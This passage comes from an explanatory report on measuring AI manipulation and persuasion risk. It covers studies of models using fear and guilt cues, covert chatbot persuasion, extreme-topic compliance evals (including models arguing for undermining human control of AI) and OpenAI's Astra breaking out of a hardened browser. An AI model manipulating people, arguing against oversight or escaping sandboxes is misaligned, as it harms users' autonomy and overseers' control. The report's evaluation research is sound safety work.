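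However, the researchers combined the experimental conditions for these comparisons. The differences show that people in India answered and acted differently in the study as a whole, but they don't show whether the model influenced them more or less than the cards did. The policies and the size of the bonuses also varied by country. Testing whether a model manipulates Indians more successfully than Britons would require comparing the odds ratios for each country.

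### More manipulation without more success

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative cues in the policy conversations. The model used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it was not. The most common cues were appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt.

More than tripling the rate of manipulative cues had no clear effect on people's beliefs. On policy, the two versions of the model strengthened beliefs in 56% and 55% of cases and flipped them in 49% and 46%, and neither difference was statistically significant. If this holds generally, a developer can't use the frequency of manipulative language to predict how often a model will change people's beliefs. It would have to test propensity and efficacy separately, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend.

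The evidence for that is narrow because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the accuracy of their automated judge. In health, the instructions to manipulate clearly raised the share of participants who flipped, from 41% when the model had only a hidden goal to 55%. In finance, they raised the share of strengthened beliefs from 42% to 49%. Without cue counts for health and finance, nobody can tell whether the cues produced these gains or the instructions made the model more forceful in other ways.

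People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting, for example. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning which cues the model uses in each conversation.

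The participants barely noticed the difference between the two versions. In the policy studies, they rated the model's helpfulness 4.24 out of 5 when it had instructions to manipulate and 4.25 when it did not. With the instructions, they agreed only slightly less that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves (3.50 against 3.64). A company relying on satisfaction ratings to detect manipulation would probably have missed it here.

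### Larger experiments on political persuasion

The largest experiments in this field measure persuasion in general, fair or unfair. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models persuade people on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants in Britain. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinions about 40% further than reading a short message by the same model. About a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of those conversations remained.

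Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Combining the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed.

Tests before release may understate how persuasive a model can become. A developer usually tests the model it plans to sell, perhaps with instructions to be persuasive. But someone who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, could train it further for persuasion and make it much more persuasive than the version tested.

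Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to pack its arguments with information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims were not necessarily what convinced people, since a model that makes many claims quickly may also make more mistakes.

The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted do not include ordinary false statements, so a model could overwhelm people with dubious statistics, change many of their minds and still receive a propensity score of zero.

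In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had estimated for video advertisements. The pro-Trump model had a smaller effect on Harris voters.

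Among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters had already firmly made up their minds about two very well-known candidates. If so, a test on an unfamiliar policy will overstate the danger a model poses to a presidential election.

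Lin and colleagues recruited their audience, and they measured what people told a survey, not how they voted.

### Smaller tests before a release

Developers need results for each new model, so their release tests are usually smaller. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google recruited 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative techniques, and 189 read flashcards. Google compared the new model with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

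On most measures, both models changed beliefs and behavior more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide. But Google found no statistically significant increase in efficacy, and the results did not come near its alert threshold.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI safety research organization FAR.AI and several universities, disputed this reading in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They pointed out that the odds of a flipped belief had more than doubled between the two models, but that the margins of error covered almost the whole chart. They think the most likely explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive and that Google had tested too few people to confirm it.

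They are right that Google's best estimate was an increase. But with such wide margins, that estimate could easily be far too high, so the data don't establish that the model had become twice as effective either. A larger sample would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flipped beliefs from 40% to 50%, a developer needs just under 400 people per model who start out opposed to the model's position, because only they can flip. The developer would have to recruit about twice that number to find them.

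Later Gemini models have also stayed below the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger experiments by Akbulut and colleagues produced a maximum of 4.76 for Gemini 3 Pro on finance but only 2.10 on policy. The maximum odds ratio for the same model can therefore more than double depending on the topic and the sample.

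Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model showed some ability to influence beliefs and behavior in one-on-one conversations. The company acknowledges that its tests may not bring out a model's full ability, and that people could misuse the model at scale if it had no safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, along with weapons and cybersecurity.

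### Willingness to persuade on extreme topics

Researchers cannot ethically test whether a chatbot could recruit volunteers for terrorism, so Kowal and colleagues measured only whether models would try. In their Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, they instruct a model to convince a user of some statement. Another language model simulates the user and objects. The statements range from the claim that cake is better than pie to calls for violence. The researchers record whether the model attempts to persuade the user or refuses.

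Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to promote mass murder, torture and the sexual abuse of children. Its predecessor complied with 35% of requests on the same topics. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none of these, but they argued for conspiracy theories and for undermining human control of AI at least 80% of the time. In August 2025, even the most cautious model in the test had attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

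Small changes to the setup affected the result. The original instructions described the exchange as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rate fell to 75%. The amount of reasoning before the answer made a bigger difference. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time with little reasoning and about 25% of the time with more. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero in both settings.

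Google had published a more reassuring result. Outside testers gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalization and threats to democracy, and found a low overall rate of overtly harmful responses. Both findings can be correct, because the rate of harmful responses depends on the requests. Most models that refuse to help with a crime have learned to recognize direct requests for such help, but they may not refuse to persuade someone else to commit the crime.

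Willingness is also much easier to change than persuasive ability. GPT and Claude improved within about six months, while Gemini's rates rose and fell between releases without a trend. A model that reliably refuses to promote terrorism doesn't directly help a recruiter, however persuasive it is on other subjects. But the test doesn't measure how many people Gemini's arguments would convince, and for some of these topics even a tiny success rate would be serious.

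### Choosing between real and simulated people

A test designer has to decide whether the model will talk to people or to software that imitates them. Simulated users cost little and can't be harmed, so a developer can run far more conversations and give the model more aggressive instructions than an ethics committee would allow with volunteers. Simulated users also make it practical to search for rare behavior and to retest a model after every change.

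But models behave differently with simulated users than with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues created simulated participants with varying levels of expertise and resistance, and reran the policy conversations with them.

| Share of responses with a manipulative cue | Real participants | Simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use manipulative cues | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
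| Told only to help the user decide | Not tested | 1.9% |

The rates with simulated users were more than twice as high. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how real and simulated participants behave in conversation. For example, a simulated user may keep arguing where a real person would lose interest.

The simulations did preserve the order, since explicit instructions produced about three times as many cues in both cases. That supports using them to compare two versions of a model, but not to predict how often real users will encounter manipulation. Simulations are even less reliable for measuring efficacy, because a simulated user who reports a change of mind shows only what one language model writes in reply to another.

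### Choosing stakes, length and comparison

Researchers cannot ethically let volunteers lose much. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small bonuses and invented products, which also meant that no participant had prior experience of the products. But people may give up an opinion about a fund they first heard of five minutes ago more easily than one about their own pension. They also have little reason to think hard about a dollar. Both effects would make the model look more powerful than it is. The experiments could also understate its power, because a real fraudster can choose victims who are lonely or frightened, and no responsible researcher would recruit people for that reason.

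So the effect outside the laboratory could be larger or smaller than the one measured in it. King also cautions that behavior in the studies does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world. Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence, and plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents.

Experiments could have more realistic stakes without endangering anyone if the model argued for something beneficial, as in the Cornell and MIT research on conspiracy theories. Such experiments can involve convictions that people have held for years. Their weakness is that the model argues for something true, and it might do much worse arguing for a falsehood.

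Short sessions are cheap, and few participants drop out. They suit a threat model in which a stranger's chatbot gets one chance to sell an investment. They reveal much less about a companion app whose users return every evening, because trust and dependence need time to develop. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a longer trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, but they studied loneliness and emotional dependence, not whether the chatbot could change people's beliefs. A developer might also replace a model before a study lasting several months is finished.

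Asking the same people again after a month is a cheaper compromise. It can distinguish a lasting change in belief from a polite answer at the end of a chat, though it can't show the effect of repeated conversations. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs only in the same session as the conversation, so their figures include any changes that faded within days.

The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing the model with flip cards shows what conversation adds to written arguments. Comparing it with a group that receives no arguments shows its total effect, and comparing it with an older model shows whether the risk is growing. To measure uplift, the most relevant comparison is with whatever a manipulator would otherwise use, often another person. *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why* (Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 2026) found that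 models can be more persuasive than people who have a financial incentive to persuade.

### Choosing instructions and participants

A tester studying misuse should give the model the manipulative instructions a misuser would give, including any details about the target that the misuser would have. Researchers disagree about how much such details help. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages adapted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from differences in how studies define and carry out personalization.

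A tester worried about unprompted manipulation should instead give the model ordinary instructions. Even the milder condition in the nine experiments gave the model a hidden goal, so the 8.8% from that condition doesn't estimate how often Gemini manipulates someone who just asks for advice. The closest figure is the 1.9% from simulated conversations in which the model was only supposed to help.

Finally, the designer has to choose whom to test. Online volunteers are easy to recruit and give a reasonable estimate of the average effect on people like them. But a model that moves opinions by 4 points on average may have moved everyone by 4 points, or moved one person in ten by 40 points and left the others unchanged. In an election, a small shift in everyone might matter only for voters who were almost undecided. For fraud or self-harm, a large shift in a few people would be far more dangerous,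 and a test with a few hundred typical adults might include hardly any of the people most at risk.

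## Estimating total harm from small effects on many people

A persuasion experiment measures the average effect of one conversation on its participants, while a severity floor refers to damage across a whole society. To estimate that damage from the experiment, an analyst has to estimate how many people would have such conversations and how long the effect would last, then multiply both by the average effect.

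### From one voter to a national margin

In a hypothetical country with 40 million voters, a campaign run with AI reaches 5% of them, or 2 million people, and 3% of those switch sides. Each of these 60,000 switched votes takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 120,000 votes, or 0.3 percentage points.

The 3% is itself the product of two rates. For example, 10% of the people reached might change their preference, and 30% of those might still hold the new preference on election day. The total then depends on reach, switching rate and persistence, and the analyst's estimate of each might be three times too high or too low.

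| | All three too high | Central estimate | All three too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 1.7% | 5% | 15% |
| Share of those who change their preference | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those who keep it until they vote | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Switched votes | about 2,200 | 60,000 | 1.6 million |
| Change in the margin | 0.01 points | 0.3 points | 8 points |

The lowest estimate is too small for anyone to detect, and the highest would overturn many comfortable victories. If each of *n* inputs could be off by a factor of *k*, their product could be off by a factor of *k<sup>n</sup>* in either direction, so three threefold errors could make an estimate 27 times too high or too low.

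Errors rarely all point the same way, so this overstates the likely range. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each threefold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The combined 90% range then extends by a factor of 3<sup>√3</sup>, or about 6.7, in each direction, which gives 0.04 to 2 points. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because an analyst who overestimates how willing people are to discuss politics with a chatbot will probably set both the reach and the switching rate too high.

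Chen, Kalla and colleagues did a similar calculation with measured inputs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw a version offering a dollar for taking part, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. In their survey experiments, an effect on opinion of about 5 percentage points remained after a month, so they estimated that these conversations would yield 57,000 votes.

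The estimate of 57,000 votes assumes that a chatbot works as well on strangers who click an advertisement as on paid volunteers. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a survey experiment's effect would remain in the real world, using video advertisements as the example. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. If the same percentages applied to chatbots, the estimate would fall to between 570 and about 34,000 votes.

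Whether AI is the cheaper tool also depends on the choice of discount. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per vote and video advertisements $100, but they applied the harshest discount to the advertisements, counting only 1% of their effect, and no discount to the chatbots. At the median discount, which counts 14% of the effect, the advertisements would cost about $7 per vote. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect.

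### Whether the effects cancel, fade or replace older ones

The hypothetical campaign had no opponent. If a rival used the same model to reach 4% of voters, it would switch 48,000 votes the other way and leave a net shift of only 12,000, or 0.06 points. Such rivalry protects the election result, but if both campaigns relied on manipulation, they would still have done process harm to as many as 3.6 million people. And the effects cancel out only if the rivals have similar reach, while nobody can match a company's reach on its own chatbot.

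Persuasion also fades. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 points at first, but only 5 points of that increase remained about five weeks later. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, it would halve roughly every three and a half weeks, and a conversation ten weeks before an election would raise support by about 2 points on election day. Campaigns can respond by waiting until the final weeks, but they will then be competing with other campaigns that also waited.

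A campaign that uses chatbots might otherwise have spent the money on ordinary propaganda. Chen and colleagues found no consistent evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than a video of a teacher or real campaign advertisements. If a party moves its budget from propaganda to chatbots, AI is responsible only for the difference in votes, which could be small or negative. This argument is weaker for groups that could never afford advertising, and for a chatbot company that pays almost nothing to reach its own users.

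Evidence from the 2024 elections gives the skeptics some support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 cases of AI-made election content from that year. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. But neither finding measures the effect on votes, and both cover images, videos and posts rather than conversations with chatbots, which people were only beginning to ask about politics.

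### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

The best test so far of persuasion in ordinary use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept the normal chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of these then had one openly persuasive conversation.

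The researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21.

Much of the gap arose because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw a mention, even after the researchers, disappointed by the first five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is also much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Among people who did receive the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded.

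Participants also rated the altered chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that biased its chatbot more strongly would run a greater risk of exposure, as happened in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where opinions are firmer. About 0.7% of conversations on their platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. They also cite Anthropic's figures showing that, in late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with its model Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

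These results make the larger numbers in the voter table look unlikely for a chatbot that hides its purpose. They are weaker evidence about what a company could do with a model trained specifically to persuade, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be restrained. The skeptical studies are also not fully independent, because Joshua Kalla is an author of this experiment, of the cost study with Chen and colleagues, and of the 2018 review that found almost no effect from campaign contact.

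### Rose's prevention paradox

Velez and colleagues still warn that effects of this size "could matter in a close election". Suppose half of the 40 million voters in the invented country use the same chatbot, half of those users oppose the candidate its owner prefers, and 1% of those opponents switch. That makes 100,000 switched votes, more than the first campaign achieved with a switching rate of 3%. In the 2024 US presidential election, about 115,000 voters switching sides in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin would have changed the winner. But the 1% is uncertain. The experiment's margin of error on the imaginary referendum ran from a shift of 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction.

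In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that the many people at low risk of a disease may account for more cases than the few at high risk, as *Combating Disease Mongering* explains. If a million people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling ill, about 1,000 of them will. If 10,000 others each have a 1 in 20 chance, only about 500 will, although each person's risk is fifty times as high.

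The pattern is common in medicine. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of moderate drinkers, who account for most alcohol-related disease because there are so many of them. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population for 29 years and found that most dementia arose among people at normal risk, and that most people at high risk never developed it.

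A model can do little harm to the typical user and still do a great deal of damage in total. A developer who searches for the most vulnerable users, or for the most shocking transcripts, could miss most of that damage. Akbulut and colleagues similarly justify studying small stakes in their experiments by arguing that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

Rose's argument doesn't hold for every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that when many cases arise within a high-risk group, concentrating on that group can be more efficient. Chatbot fraud and emotional dependence may well fit this pattern, while the harm from political persuasion may well come mostly from small effects on many people, but nobody has good enough data to be sure of either.

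Rose also recognized that measures against widespread small risks are hard to defend because each person gains little from them, yet everyone is exposed to their side effects. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that public support for such measures may be weak as a result. A safeguard that made a chatbot less persuasive would have the same problem, since the people it protected would not know that it had helped them.

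### Converting votes and autonomy into deaths or dollars

Rose could add up his cases because they all involved the same disease. But harms from manipulation come in different units, and a minimum severity set in deaths or dollars leaves out distorted votes and undermined judgment.

Economists have a method for converting deaths into money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, and governments use it to decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth building.

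AI risk documents convert deaths into dollars at different rates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, treats 12,000 expected deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, or about $8.3 million per death. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks on a severity scale whose top level is more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which implies about $100,000 per death.

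| Document | Deaths | Money | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, top level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Righetti | 12,000 | about $100 billion | about $8 million |
| California's frontier AI law | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | thousands | hundreds of billions | roughly $100 million |

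The last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the people who wrote these thresholds probably did not intend them as prices. Still, the highest implied value is about a thousand times the lowest, even though this is the one conversion that economists have studied for decades.

Saeri and colleagues also tried to place political harm on the same scale, listing "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" at the top level alongside the million deaths and the $100 billion. On average, experts gave false or misleading information from AI a 12.8% chance of causing harm at that level between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But the researchers warn that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Experts could have been thinking about deaths, money or the end of democracy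 when they gave their ratings, and the average cannot be used to tell which.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm as a common basis for comparing companies' thresholds. They measure harm in dollars for cyberattacks and in casualties for biological attacks. The value of a statistical life could be used to convert casualties to dollars, but they prefer not to add "a contestable conversion parameter". For AI systems that speed up AI research, they replace harm with the rate of AI progress. They don't attempt a measure for manipulation.

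An analyst could extend the economists' method by asking people what they would pay to avoid being manipulated. But the method relies on people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, and manipulation interferes with those choices. Someone manipulated by a chatbot may feel grateful to it and report no loss. Pricing a distorted vote is even harder, because supporters of the candidate who gained from it might pay to keep the distortion.

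The alternative is to count deaths, money lost, people manipulated and votes changed separately, each with its own threshold. This would at least stop votes and autonomy from counting as zero, but it would still require a moral judgment. A regulator who set one threshold at 50 deaths and another at 100,000 distorted votes would have to explain why the two deserved the same response.

### Whether estimates for weapons are any better

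Google uses its estimates of harm from weapons scenarios to decide which scenarios deserve attention first, even though those estimates are highly uncertain. The published models of weapons risk show how wide the uncertainty is.

Righetti estimated the risk that an individual or very small group would start an epidemic. His model has the same structure as the voter arithmetic, but with six factors instead of three: how many people of each type exist, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people the epidemic would kill. He estimates about 2,000 expected deaths a year without advanced AI assistance. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added safeguards, his estimate rises to 14,000, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000.

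Six biosecurity experts and five forecasters with strong records gave their own estimates for the same scenario, ranging from 550 to 250,000 deaths with a median of 8,000. In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities.

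| Estimate | Central value | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented voter campaign, 90% range | 0.3 points | 0.04 to 2 points | 45 |
| Epidemic with AI help, Righetti | 14,000 deaths a year | 1,200 to 305,000 | about 250 |
| The same scenario, his reviewers | 8,000 deaths a year | 550 to 250,000 | about 450 |

The voter range is calculated from invented errors, so the table doesn't prove that manipulation is easier to estimate than bioterrorism. The range would be much wider with the sixtyfold disagreement that Chen and colleagues found over a single factor. But a company that accepts an epidemic estimate with a 250-fold range can't reject a manipulation estimate just because its range is wide.

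Cyber risk has more data, but its models are still rough. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each of a different attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine human experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one attack, ransomware against smaller businesses. Language models simulating experts made estimates for all nine. Where the human and simulated estimates could be compared, the humans predicted a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Uncertainty grew as the assumed AI became more capable, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

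Like the voter arithmetic, these models leave out most of the other side's response. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would adapt. Anterola and colleagues did test this in their own cyber model. They estimated that public access to a very capable AI model would add about $68 billion a year in gross damage, but only about $31 billion if defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the most common kinds of attack.

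Those common attacks, which are phishing, business email fraud and ordinary malware, account for about 73% of the $68 billion, and few of them would come near a severity floor alone. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the split is partly an assumption of their model, but it suggests that much of the harm from cyberattacks is itself diffuse. Analysts can still estimate it, because victims usually know they have lost something and can say how much. In 2024, the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 each. Even so, Anterola and colleagues base their model on an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

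The range of estimates for manipulation therefore differs in width from the range for weapons only by degree, and better evidence could narrow both. Researchers can test parts of both chains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial, and the eight-week chatbot experiment measured reach, which had previously been guessed.

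Estimates of harm from manipulation differ in kind from those for weapons because people may not agree on what the final number means. Righetti's reviewers disagreed about how many people would die, but they agreed that the deaths would be a harm. Two analysts who agreed that a chatbot had manipulated 60,000 voters could still disagree about how that compares with 50 deaths, and more data would not settle that. When manipulation ends in stolen money, the harm can be measured in the same units as cybercrime, and a developer could rank scenarios by expected loss, as Google does for weapons. The developer could also rank election scenarios by votes changed, but it would have no agreed way to rank them against fraud.

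## Setting a capability threshold that triggers action

Developers can set a capability threshold without first agreeing on a common unit of harm. The threshold works only if testers can tell whether a model has the capability, and if serious harm becomes much more likely once a model reaches the threshold. Developers also need some warning before a model gets there, because safeguards take time to build. Those safeguards must reduce the harm that the threshold is about.

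### How a cyber threshold delayed Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for its then-unreleased model Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On August 18, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards.

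That run restarted on August 28, and on September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

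OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's release had been delayed by some weeks and that only a small group, including the US government, would get access to its full cyber abilities at first. OpenAI released Astra later in September and described it as its first model to reach the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026).

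The threshold was only one cause of the delay. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the breach had shown how urgent they were. An outsider can't tell how much of the delay came from the threshold and how much from the breach. But the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, and according to Forlini the company had never paused any development over safety before.

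Three things made this threshold usable. Experts could recognize the ability because an attack on a browser either works or fails. OpenAI had about six months' warning, since it had released its first model at the level below, High, in February. Few customers need to write attacks on unknown flaws, so the company could reserve that ability for vetted users and still release the rest of the model.

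### The persuasion scale OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI once had a comparable scale for persuasion. In the first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023), it reasoned that strongly persuasive content is rare because it takes people a lot of work, whereas a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allowed at almost no cost. Each level therefore describes the kind of human persuasion that a model could match at that cost. The last column gives the rule for a model that still posed that level of risk after safeguards.

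| Level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI thought it mattered | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact | Release allowed |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a random person | Like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce | Release allowed |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections | Development allowed, but no release |
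| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy | No further development |

Researchers can test the two lower levels by showing some volunteers an article written by a model and others one written by a person, then comparing how far opinions move. OpenAI's August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o placed that model just inside the medium level. The model's political articles and chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

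OpenAI also rated its later models o1 and o3-mini as medium. It tested them on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. Raters scored the models' replies at about the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies. OpenAI said it would consider a score above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman, but it did not tie that figure to a level in its framework.

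The upper levels are much harder to test. OpenAI did not define a "country-wide change agent". If it meant someone like the leader of a mass movement, an experiment on a chatbot's arguments can't reproduce the fame, office and timing that give such a person much of their influence. To test the Critical level directly, researchers would have to persuade volunteers to act against their own interests, which is ethical only when the stakes are trivial.

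The gap between an opinion piece and a national movement is also wide, so a model could have become far more persuasive than GPT-4o while still rated Medium. The scale would therefore have given little warning before a model reached High. OpenAI dropped the scale in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the framework.

### Google's exploratory level, phrase by phrase

Google's manipulation threshold does not compare models with people, and Google must judge how to apply nearly every phrase in it. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must result from interactions with the model, and it must be one that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

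"Systematically" probably means reliably and across many people, but it could also mean across many subjects. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better than flip cards at strengthening beliefs about finance, but not about health. A model could cross the threshold on finance alone if Google judges each subject separately, but might stay below it if Google judges all subjects together.

"Substantially" could refer to how much each person changes or to how many people change. A model that talks one person in fifty into handing over their savings has a large effect on a small share of people. Google's framework gives no figure for either measure. It also requires changes in beliefs *and* behavior, so on a literal reading, a model that altered political opinions without affecting what people did would not meet the threshold.

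A context counts as high-stakes only once Google has identified it, and the framework does not list any. If a companion chatbot turned its users against their families, the threshold would cover this only after Google had identified close relationships as a high-stakes context. The threshold also refers to "interactions" in the plural, which could include months of daily conversation, while pre-release tests usually last a single session.

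"Severe" is not defined by a number of deaths or dollars. Version 3.1 introduced a lower type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and another for models that might undermine human control. It may add more, but it has not set one for manipulation, so manipulation that does real but moderate damage to many people has no threshold of its own.

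The framework doesn't give a number for the alert threshold either. When a model crosses it, Google assesses how close the model is to the full threshold and prepares a response. If Google decides the model is still far from the full threshold and the risk is acceptable, the response can include moving the alert threshold. This is sensible if a test proves too easy, but outsiders can't tell when an unpublished threshold has moved.

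Some of this vagueness is deliberate, since Google labels the level exploratory and expects to revise it. But two competent teams could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached the level, and further testing might not settle the question the way a working attack did for Astra.

### What Europe asks for and what companies have published

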